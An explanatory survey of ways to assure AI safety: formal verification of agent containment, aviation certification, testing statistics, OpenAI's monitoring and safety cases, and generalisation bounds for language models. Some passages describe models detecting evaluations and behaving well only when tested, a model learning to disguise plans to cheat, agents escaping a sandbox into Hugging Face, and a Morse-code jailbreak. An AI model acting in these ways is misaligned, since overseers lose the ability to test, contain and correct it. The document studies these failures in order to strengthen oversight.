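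The drone is guaranteed to stay inside the fence if it starts in R, its sensors are accurate, the monitor runs on time and the model of its motion is right. If a tailwind that the model does not allow for cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, a drone 12 metres from the fence needs 12.5 metres to stop. It crosses the fence even though the monitor and backup both work as designed.

Nothing here guarantees that the drone delivers its parcel or avoids a person standing inside the fence. The backup may also take over so often that the learned controller is of little use, especially if the engineers chose a cautious R. The method also needs a safe state that the system can stay in. A drone can land, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a system that gives medical advice.

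HACMS built a safeguard of this kind in its last phase. A verified geofence overrode the helicopter's other software whenever the helicopter was about to leave a defined area, and seL4 protected the geofence from tampering. In the final demonstration, malware could not take the helicopter out of its zone, whether it was introduced by a corrupt maintenance worker or came preinstalled on a camera. This is good evidence for the method because malware is designed to cause harm, whereas most faults in a learned controller are accidents.

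### What aviation regulators ask of a learned component

A monitor helps less when the learned component is itself the source of information. If a neural network finds the runway in a camera image, there may be no simple program that can check whether the runway is there, in which case developers need evidence that the network itself is reliable.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out what such evidence should contain in a March 2024 concept paper covering systems that assist people and systems that act under human oversight. Applicants should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are ε-δ limits on the gap between error in development and error in operation. EASA concedes that such limits for neural networks are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data", based on a 2020 report it wrote with Daedalean, a company that has tested a landing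 guidance system that uses machine learning.

Until theorists find sharper bounds, EASA points applicants to simple Hoeffding-style bounds calculated from a separate test set. These would not cover systems that continue to learn in use, which EASA does not currently accept.

Applicants must choose measures of robustness, meaning how stable the model is when its inputs change slightly, and state what levels are acceptable. The changes should represent the conditions of use, which for a runway camera might mean glare, rain on the lens and vibration.

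EASA also asks for evidence for φ, the assumption that operation will resemble the data. Applicants have to define the range of conditions in which the system will work, then show that their data cover that range and come from the right distribution. One suggested method divides the range into boxes and counts the examples in each. Six conditions, such as altitude and time of day, with ten steps each, produce a million boxes. EASA says nobody can list every possible image background, and that judging whether data are complete usually requires extensive work by experts. So even if an applicant proves a bound correctly, the case that it applies in flight depends partly on expert judgment.

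EASA's concept paper is guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first of two stages. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human may be remote or absent. The standards bodies EUROCAE (European) and SAE (American) have a joint working group on AI, which EASA lists among its partners in developing guidance.

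In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask how an applicant has verified its model's generalisation and robustness. It also says that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Run-time assurance rests on the same reasoning, that a complete check on the output removes the need to trust whatever produced it.

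The first approvals are likely to be for narrow functions, starting with systems that warn of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

### Proofs about the software around an agent

In AI agents that work on computers, the language model only produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions such as opening a file or running a tool. This software can also be checked exactly. Moon and Varshney (2026) prove in *Containment Verification* that it obeys a policy whatever the model produces.

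The proof is written in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. It represents the machine learning model as a procedure with no body, so it must cover every action on a fixed list that the procedure could return. The proof first describes an ideal checker and shows that it permits only effects within the policy, for every possible sequence of actions. It then shows that each step of the program's formal model matches a step of the ideal checker, so the program's effects also stay within the policy.

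Moon and Varshney call the result independent of alignment, meaning that it holds whether or not the model's behaviour fits what people want. The proof covers every action on the list the model chooses from and assumes nothing about the model's training, intelligence or motives, so it applies to deceptive and honest models alike. A more capable model therefore can't defeat the guarantee by choosing its actions more cleverly, though it might find a way around the checked software.

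They tested the method on PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, with an interface of four kinds of action. The verified version lets an agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program.

The main assumption is that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the checked interface. The proof does not cover the underlying operating system, which can have its own flaws. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux vulnerability that lets attackers gain extra privileges and went undisclosed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified software inside a conventional sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

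Moon and Varshney's experiments also produced a correct but useless proof. They used a standard template for the policy, and for one agent the template did not match what the agent did. When the language models had access to the agent's code, they left the mismatched field empty, so the rule about that field was true because it applied to nothing. The specification passed all three quality checks that Moon and Varshney had designed, and Dafny accepted the proof.

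The phrase "independent of alignment" is accurate for the effects that the policy rules out, but the guarantee covers less as the agent is permitted to do more. If an agent can run any command on a computer, the proof shows little more than that it ran commands. If an approved tool sends email, the agent can send a convincing lie, because the policy does not check whether messages are true. Customers want agents with many tools, and each tool adds permitted actions whose safety depends on the model.

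### The Safeguarded AI programme changes course

A British research programme has moved from seeking guarantees for whole systems towards seeking them for parts. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is backing the programme with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

The programme began in 2024 with a plan close to the framework of Dalrymple, its first director. According to *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new programme thesis of May 2026, the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should reach users only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

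Part of the money was for training AI systems to use the programme's mathematical tools. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explains why Dalrymple cancelled this. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the skills he wanted to pay for would soon appear anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and they did. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

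ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for applications in the physical world and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally dangerous model without going through it. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

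Dalrymple's leading example in November 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now use the internet. The latest funding call, which closed in July 2026, had one track for building verified components and another for attacking them. This pairing resembles Fisher's HACMS program, and Fisher is now ARIA's chief executive. The thesis still includes physical systems as a later goal. It describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a proof about how they behave together.

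ARIA's stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment. They are not evidence that a gatekeeper would fail technically, because the programme cancelled the larger demonstrations before anyone built them. But the change does give the guarantees a different purpose. A gatekeeper would limit what a powerful AI could do, while a verified firewall protects a power grid from attackers, including those who use AI, but does not change the AI itself.

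### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

The main objection to verifying parts is that each part can meet its requirement while the whole system does harm. Suppose a company runs two agents and has proved that each follows its policy. The first may read customer records and write to a shared folder, but it has no access to email. The second may read the folder and send email, but it can't open the records. If the first agent copies the records into the folder and the second emails them to a stranger, both agents have obeyed their policies and both proofs are correct.

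Compositional verification is a way to find such problems in advance. Engineers give each part a contract, which states what the part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. They prove that each part keeps its guarantee when its assumptions hold. They must also show that the other parts, or known facts about the environment, satisfy those assumptions, and that the guarantees together imply the requirement for the whole system.

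The company requires that no customer record leave the building. The second agent can guarantee this only by assuming that the shared folder contains no customer records. Nothing in the first agent's contract ensures that, so the proof fails before anyone switches the agents on. The company can then forbid the first agent from copying records into the folder. The method requires engineers to prove that the parts are safe together, rather than assume it because each part is safe alone.

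HACMS used contracts of this kind to check properties of entire vehicles. Its researchers proved, for example, that the quadcopter's motors would eventually respond to every valid message that reached it. CompCert, an even clearer case, translates a program in more than ten stages. Each stage has its own proof that it preserves the program's meaning, so the whole translation preserves it too. Writing and proving CompCert took three person-years, compared with thirteen for seL4. Fisher and colleagues think this is partly because a kernel is harder to divide into separate stages.

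Learned components are harder to fit into this scheme because it is difficult to write contracts for them that are both useful and provable. "The camera network detects every aircraft within two kilometres" would be a useful guarantee, but nobody knows how to prove it. A statistical contract is more realistic. If tests show that the network misses at most 1% of aircraft, and the avoidance system fails in at most 0.1% of encounters, then the two together fail in at most 1.1% of encounters. This bound holds only while the encounters in service resemble those in the tests.

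Contracts also cover only the connections that engineers have described. If the company's two agents could influence each other through an employee who reads one agent's report and gives instructions to the other, the contracts would need to include the employee. Ammann's programme aims to develop a common mathematical language for describing software, physical motion, chance and neural networks, and for combining proofs about them. She calls the approach a "bet", and the algebra that Russell and colleagues found missing in 2015 is still a research project.

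## The case for relying on tests, monitoring and safety cases

A company that must decide this month whether to release a model can't wait for a mathematical theory of how to combine proofs. Some researchers, and in practice the companies that build the largest models, therefore put measurement first. They test a system before release, monitor it in use, and explain in writing why the evidence shows it is safe enough. Most of them don't reject proof, but they think it can establish too little about these systems, and too late, to be the main research priority.

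### Why proof should not lead

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) replies to the two papers that call for proofs about whole systems. Dickson first points out that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it can't hurt anyone, or a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it can't make smallpox. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if nobody worried about advanced AI, so he takes their absence as a sign that they are far from practical.

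Dickson then looks at a case where engineers used proof on a physical system. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The proof did not cover the descent itself, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If verification had prevented every software failure, and nothing else had gone wrong on those missions, the success rate would have risen from about 50% to about 60%, a worthwhile gain that would still leave most of the failures.

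Dickson expects proof to cover even less of the danger from AI, because the worst threats involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely. It is also hard to state requirements such as that a chatbot should not mislead people, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Model size is another obstacle. The crude calculation already gave a useless bound for a program with a million yes-or-no settings, and current models have many more.

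He also doubts that such a proof would be as easy for anyone to check as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Even if the reasoning is correct, a buyer must also know that the proof describes the machine they have, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even tell which program is answering. Dickson concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require continuous inspection, with access to hardware and source code that AI companies are unlikely to grant.

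The argument from missing examples is weaker than it looks, because engineers have proved properties of aircraft in motion, as in the analysis of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Those proofs hold only if the equations of motion are right. One reader replied to Dickson that he criticises the most ambitious proposals and overlooks narrower ones. Proving that any given DNA sequence is harmless might require a simulated human body, but proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens would not. Dickson himself recommends verifying the code of AI systems that may run power plants and water treatment. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the total risk such proofs would remove.

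Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a similar position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says he likes formal verification and wants a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers claim far too much for it.

### What clean trials establish

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean trials leave open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

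(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The Hoeffding formula gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points for the same number of trials, because it has to work for every error rate, including those near 50%.

Like the earlier ε-δ guarantees, this one doesn't require understanding how the system works, which is a large part of testing's appeal. A team that can recognise failures can apply the rule today to a model of any size.

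Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many people use the system. If a chatbot holds ten million conversations a day, a failure rate just below 0.1% means almost 10,000 failures a day. Showing that it fails less than once a day would take 30 million trials without a failure. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. If the developers then repair the fault, the result is a new system, and strictly they should start counting again.

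Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million miles, or about 275 million, without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If one person died during the test, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles in total.

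Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. The company reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It could show this with less than half of RAND's mileage because serious injuries are much more common than deaths. Concluding that the cars also prevent deaths requires assuming that whatever avoids injuries also avoids fatal crashes. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the total combines the records of several software versions.

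Waymo also collected most of this evidence by carrying passengers on public roads. A city can accept that because even a terrible crash harms a limited number of people, and engineers can learn from it. Nobody could collect evidence comparable to 275 million miles of driving about a failure that ends human control, because people could not correct the system and try again after the first failure.

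### When the trials mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent draws from the conditions of use, but test designers can't include conditions they haven't thought of. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after its release. The model could have passed any number of tests in plain English without revealing this flaw.

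If a share q of real requests belongs to kinds that never appeared in the tests, the system might fail on all of them, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3/n to about 3/n + q. With q at 1%, 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and more trials of the same sort cannot bring it below 1%. An attacker who sends only the untested kinds of request pushes q towards 100%.

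Tests are also less informative if the model can detect them. Suppose a model would misbehave at some rate r in real use but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test. If it mistakes only one test in a hundred for real use, 3,000 trials provide as much information as 30. The limit on r is then about 10%, a hundred times higher than the naive calculation suggests. If a dangerous model detects every test, it will have the same clean record as a safe one, so testing can't distinguish them. A model could get the same result without detecting tests reliably, by behaving well whenever it was unsure.

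Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well over a year old, scored 0.83. This means that, given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the first as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. The result shows that the model could often recognise tests, but not that it behaved differently in them. The evidence that models do behave differently comes from the experiments that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues cite.

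Developers can respond by measuring whether models recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI advises developers to track this awareness and set thresholds at which it blocks further work. Such thresholds help only if the measurement detects awareness that a model doesn't mention.

### Watching systems in use

Monitoring avoids part of the problem because developers observe real use and don't have to guess which requests people will send. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company runs evaluations throughout training and deployment and uses the results to plan its safeguards.

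OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited use inside the company, in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI takes this as support for iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system in stages and learning from each. That is fair for failures of this size, but the episode also shows that a model can pass its tests and then do something its makers did not foresee.

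In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain very capable models, and should add monitoring and other layers. Supporters of guarantees can draw the opposite conclusion, because the test itself harmed an outside company, and Bengio uses escapes of this kind as evidence that current training methods produce dangerous agents. The incident shows that ordinary containment, backed by testing, was not good enough, but a verified sandbox might also have failed, since a proof would have covered only the escape routes its authors had described.

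OpenAI's monitoring has since become more thorough. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), one set of programs inspects the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers.

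Monitoring is attractive because the company can afford a fifth more computing and can start now, whereas nobody can produce a proof about such a model. However, an hour may pass between the first sign of a violation and a pause. That is quick enough to stop a long training run from going further wrong, but it may be too slow to stop an agent from copying data to an outside computer.

Monitors also depend on systems leaving readable signs of what they are doing. Song and colleagues describe a model that openly planned to cheat on programming tasks, then learned to disguise such plans when its developer trained it not to make them. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's new guidelines are meant to avoid this by hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. The model then gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent to a grader.

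OpenAI describes its overall approach as defence in depth, with four layers of protection so that no single one has to be perfect. If each layer missed one harmful action in ten and the misses were independent, one harmful action in 10,000 would get past all four. If the same trick defeated every layer, one in ten would. The true figure depends on how often one weakness affects several layers, and a capable agent that is trying to get through will look for such weaknesses.

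### What a safety case contains

Test results, monitoring records and containment measures are not enough on their own to decide whether a system should be used. In aviation and nuclear power, companies combine them in a safety case, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* defines as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, likewise say the argument must be defensible and specific to a particular context. A safety case for letting a model answer questions therefore doesn't justify letting it run programs on a company's computers.

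The simplest such argument is that a system isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question. When the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began work on safety cases, it wrote that capability tests were sufficient for the models of the time, because those models could not cause severe harms such as an irreversible loss of human control. A developer can no longer make that argument once a model has the capability. By August 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. A developer in that position has to argue that the model won't use the ability, or that other safeguards will stop it.

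OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The guidelines cover training only, not use by staff or customers. They ask for evidence on three technical matters:

- **Alignment:** whether the training tasks reward cheating, and how the model behaves in tests, including tests designed to provoke the worst behaviour.
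- **Containment:** how the sandbox and the computers around it keep the model in, and what happened when other models tried to break out.
- **Monitoring:** whether the monitors catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and whether a run stops automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

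A set of claims that outside assessors are now checking gives a better idea of how such an argument fits together. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
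2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, monitors could detect that reasoning.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a search of the company's records that finds no attempts is good evidence only if an attempt would have left visible signs. The second depends on the models not recognising the tests. Four seemingly independent reasons for confidence may therefore rest on one assumption, that the models can't hide what they are doing, and a good safety case has to make such dependencies explicit.

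Each step of a proof follows by fixed rules, whereas the steps of a safety case only make its conclusion more likely. Reviewers have to judge how much more likely, and competent reviewers may disagree. A safety case also covers only the hazards that people thought to list, while a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. But a safety case can address questions that no theorem can, such as whether the tests resembled real use or whether staff will answer an alert at night.

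Proofs and safety cases can be combined. A proof that a sandbox blocks certain actions could be one piece of evidence in a safety case. A proof also needs something like a safety case, because somebody has to argue from evidence that its assumptions hold in the world. EASA requires this of anyone who claims an error bound for a runway camera.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that full compliance would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, about the practice of listing risks one by one. By November 2026, OpenAI counted safety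 cases among the processes it had introduced and said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Outside assessment should make safety cases somewhat more credible. According to thezvi, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If it does, readers will have to take some of the argument on trust, which is a problem that checkable proofs were meant to avoid.

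### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from universities, governments and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The resulting document, by Song and colleagues, gives this broad group's views on both testing and proof.

It recommends research on formal verification and on quantitative limits on risk, like those that industry standards set for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But it says that with current models and methods, these techniques cannot provide strong assurance about how the most advanced systems behave. It also says that the alternative, current testing, is "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", and that many measurements may not capture what they are meant to measure or carry over to real use.

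The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026), an assessment for governments chaired by Bengio, says that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

Russell, Tegmark and Bengio were on the committee that planned the Singapore document, and Dalrymple was a contributor. People who had argued for guarantees of whole systems therefore helped write the statement that nobody could yet provide them for the most advanced models. The document also lists narrower uses for formal verification than the plans of 2023 and 2024 did, namely code written by AI, the software around a model, and the measures that contain it.

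## Whether learning theory can bound the error of the models now in use

Theorists can now prove informative limits on the error of some language models with billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which nobody could do in 2015. Most of these limits apply to a compressed copy of a model or to a small change to it, and they concern average error on data like the training data. A test on held-out data usually gives a tighter limit on the same error.

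### Why counting functions fails

Classical learning theory improves on the crude calculation for a million yes-or-no settings by using the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. The proved margin grows with this dimension. If a class can fit any labels on n examples, a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that a classifier from that class has learned anything.

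In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, after replacing every label with a random one. The networks still learned to reproduce all 50,000 labels, but their error on new pictures was about 90%, the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, one of the same networks labelled up to 89% of new pictures correctly.

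This experiment rules out useful bounds that depend only on the network's design and the number of examples, because such a bound must be the same for both training runs. In the run with random labels, training error was zero and true error was 90%, so the margin must be at least 90 percentage points, even for the network that learned real labels. A useful bound has to depend on something that differs between the two trained networks.

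Bounds based on the size of a network's weights are usually far too large. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated a recent bound of this kind for a small network that reads handwritten digits. It limits the error to about 314 million per cent, and for a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 the figure is 22 digits long.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that better measures of size might not help. Uniform convergence means showing that measured error is close to true error for every function in some set at once. They constructed cases where this method fails even when the set is limited to the functions that training tends to find. In one, a network learned to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in 1,000 dimensions, and did well on new points.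 They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points looked like an ordinary sample, but the network got nearly all of them wrong. Its measured error on that sample was close to 100% even though its true error was low, so no proof can show that the two errors always stay close.

Their result concerns networks as trained, in particular settings. Most of the progress since has come from proving something about an altered network instead.

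### Paying for each bit

The compression bound depends on how short a description we can give of the function the network learned, rather than on how many functions the network could represent. Its derivation takes four steps.

1. Before looking at the data, fix a code that writes every possible model as a string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. If model h takes L(h) bits, a standard result called Kraft's inequality says that the numbers 2^(−L(h)), added up over all models, come to at most 1.
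2. For any one model chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its true error exceeding its error on n independent examples by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²).
3. Allow model h a failure probability of δ × 2^(−L(h)). These allowances add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no model exceeds its limit.
4. Set exp(−2nε²) equal to the allowance and solve for ε.

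The result is

true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The limit holds for all models at once, so it applies to whichever model a training procedure selects using the data. The earlier calculation divided δ equally among N candidates. This one gives larger shares to models with short descriptions, so their limits are tighter.

A network with 25 million parameters, stored at 32 bits each, has an L of 800 million bits. If it trains on 1.2 million images, about the size of ImageNet, and δ is 0.05, the added term is √(554.5 million / 2.4 million), or about 15. The resulting bound of about 1,500% is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100%. If engineers can compress the network to 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, the added term falls to about 0.34. A compressed network with a training error of 20% would then have a true error of at most 54%, which is a meaningful guarantee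 for a task with a thousand classes. Reducing the added term to 5 percentage points would require compressing the network to about 8,650 bits, roughly one kilobyte, or training the uncompressed network on 111 billion images.

The same formula distinguishes Zhang's two networks. A random label from ten equally likely classes carries about 3.3 bits, so a network that has memorised 50,000 of them must contain about 166,000 bits, and no code can be expected to describe it in far fewer. The added term is then at least 107 percentage points. A network that has found a real pattern may have a much shorter description, but someone still has to find that description.

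If compression changes the model's answers, the guarantee applies only to the compressed model. The description may leave out anything fixed before anyone looked at the n examples, such as the network's layout or even a complete network trained on other data. This makes bounds for large language models much easier to get, as long as the earlier data were separate from the n examples.

### Paying for a range of models instead

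PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, generalises this argument from one model to a probability distribution over models. The user chooses a distribution P before seeing the data, called the prior, and training produces another distribution Q, called the posterior. For each prediction, the system draws a model at random from Q. One standard form of the theorem is

true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n )

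KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q away from P. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). With a prior that gives each model probability 2^(−L(h)), this equals L(h) ln 2, and the result is the compression bound apart from a small logarithmic term.

Spreading Q out can make the bound much tighter. Suppose P allows 1,024 equally likely values for one weight. If Q picks a single value, the divergence is ln 1,024, or 10 bits. If 256 of the values work equally well, Q can be spread evenly over all 256, and the divergence is only ln 4, or 2 bits. Each weight therefore adds little to the divergence if small random changes to the weights barely affect the network's answers. However, the guarantee then covers a network whose weights are randomly perturbed at each prediction.

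Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They trained a network with about 470,000 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to distinguish 0–4 from 5–9. They proved that a randomised version of this network had an error of at most 16.1%. Its measured error was 3.4%, compared with 1.8% for the original network. When they trained a similar network on random labels, the bound rose to 135%, as it should, because random labels cannot be predicted from the images.

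Sanae Lotfi and colleagues returned to single, compressed models in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They trained networks along a limited number of random directions, then rounded and compressed the resulting numbers. For CIFAR-10 they proved that the error was at most 58.2%, while good networks already had errors below 10%. For ImageNet the limit was 93.5%. When they first trained on part of the data and counted only the later changes, the CIFAR-10 limit fell to 16.6%, but most of the learning had happened in the first stage, which was not counted.

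### Language models and the next token

Language models train by predicting the next token, and theorists usually bound the loss on that task. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 15.6 bits. The loss is infinite if the model gives the correct token zero probability, so theorists first mix a small amount of this uniform distribution into the model's predictions.

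*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) proves that a compressed version of GPT-2's smallest model, with 124 million parameters, has a loss of at most about 12.1 bits. This bound is better than guessing but far above the actual loss of such models, partly because it counts each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2024) counts each token instead, which greatly increases the number of examples, and gives bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

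Tokens in a text are not independent, so bounding the loss over them requires a different theorem. That theorem also bounds a different quantity, the model's average loss if a fresh next token were drawn for each context in the training text. It doesn't directly bound the loss on a new document, whose contexts were not in the training text.

Marc Finzi and colleagues used a sharper theorem of this kind in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). They studied the Pythia family of models, rounding each parameter to about four bits. In a simplified form of their result, the added term is

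C ln V + (Σ + √2)√C

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, Σ measures how much the loss varies, and C is approximately L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. A common rule for making the best use of computing power is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. At four bits per parameter, C is then 0.139. Even with Σ set to zero, the bound adds about 2.9 bits to the training loss.

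With parameter rounding, the description still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, regardless of how much the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training instead. A student model repeatedly generates candidate batches of training data, and a teacher model that has trained on real data picks one of them for the student to train on. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and the random numbers it used can rebuild the trained student from the list of choices. Each choice takes few bits if the student and teacher already make similar predictions, so the length of the description depends on how much the student had to learn.

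For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, this gives a description of around one bit per parameter, which reduces the smallest possible added term in the simplified formula from 2.9 bits to 0.9. For models with up to about a billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds than four-bit rounding could give even if rounding did not make the models any worse. Their bounds also became tighter as the models grew, because the number of bits per parameter fell.

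The guarantee covers the student, though, not the teacher that somebody might want to use. Nobody has written out the full description for such a model either. Finding the right batches could take time exponential in the number of bits, so Qiu and colleagues simulate the process and calculate an upper limit on the description's expected length. They argue that the real length stays close to the expected length.

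### Guarantees for a small change

Companies often adapt an existing model to a particular job. If that model was fixed before anyone drew the new training data, a bound on the adapted model's error has to account only for the adaptation, which may be tiny.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves such bounds for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems or code with unit tests. A language model picks its words partly at random, which would normally complicate the proof. The paper avoids this problem by drawing the random numbers first. The answer is then a fixed function of the question, the model and those numbers, so the compression argument applies.

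They first trained a large adaptation in the usual way, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it. This is valid because the bound depends only on the final model, not on how they found it. The small adaptation has 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The one for mathematics takes up 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte, and was trained on 456,285 problems. For an adaptation of that size and that many problems, the formula subtracts about 11 percentage points from the accuracy measured on a sample of the problems. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the adapted model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The small adaptations kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' accuracy.

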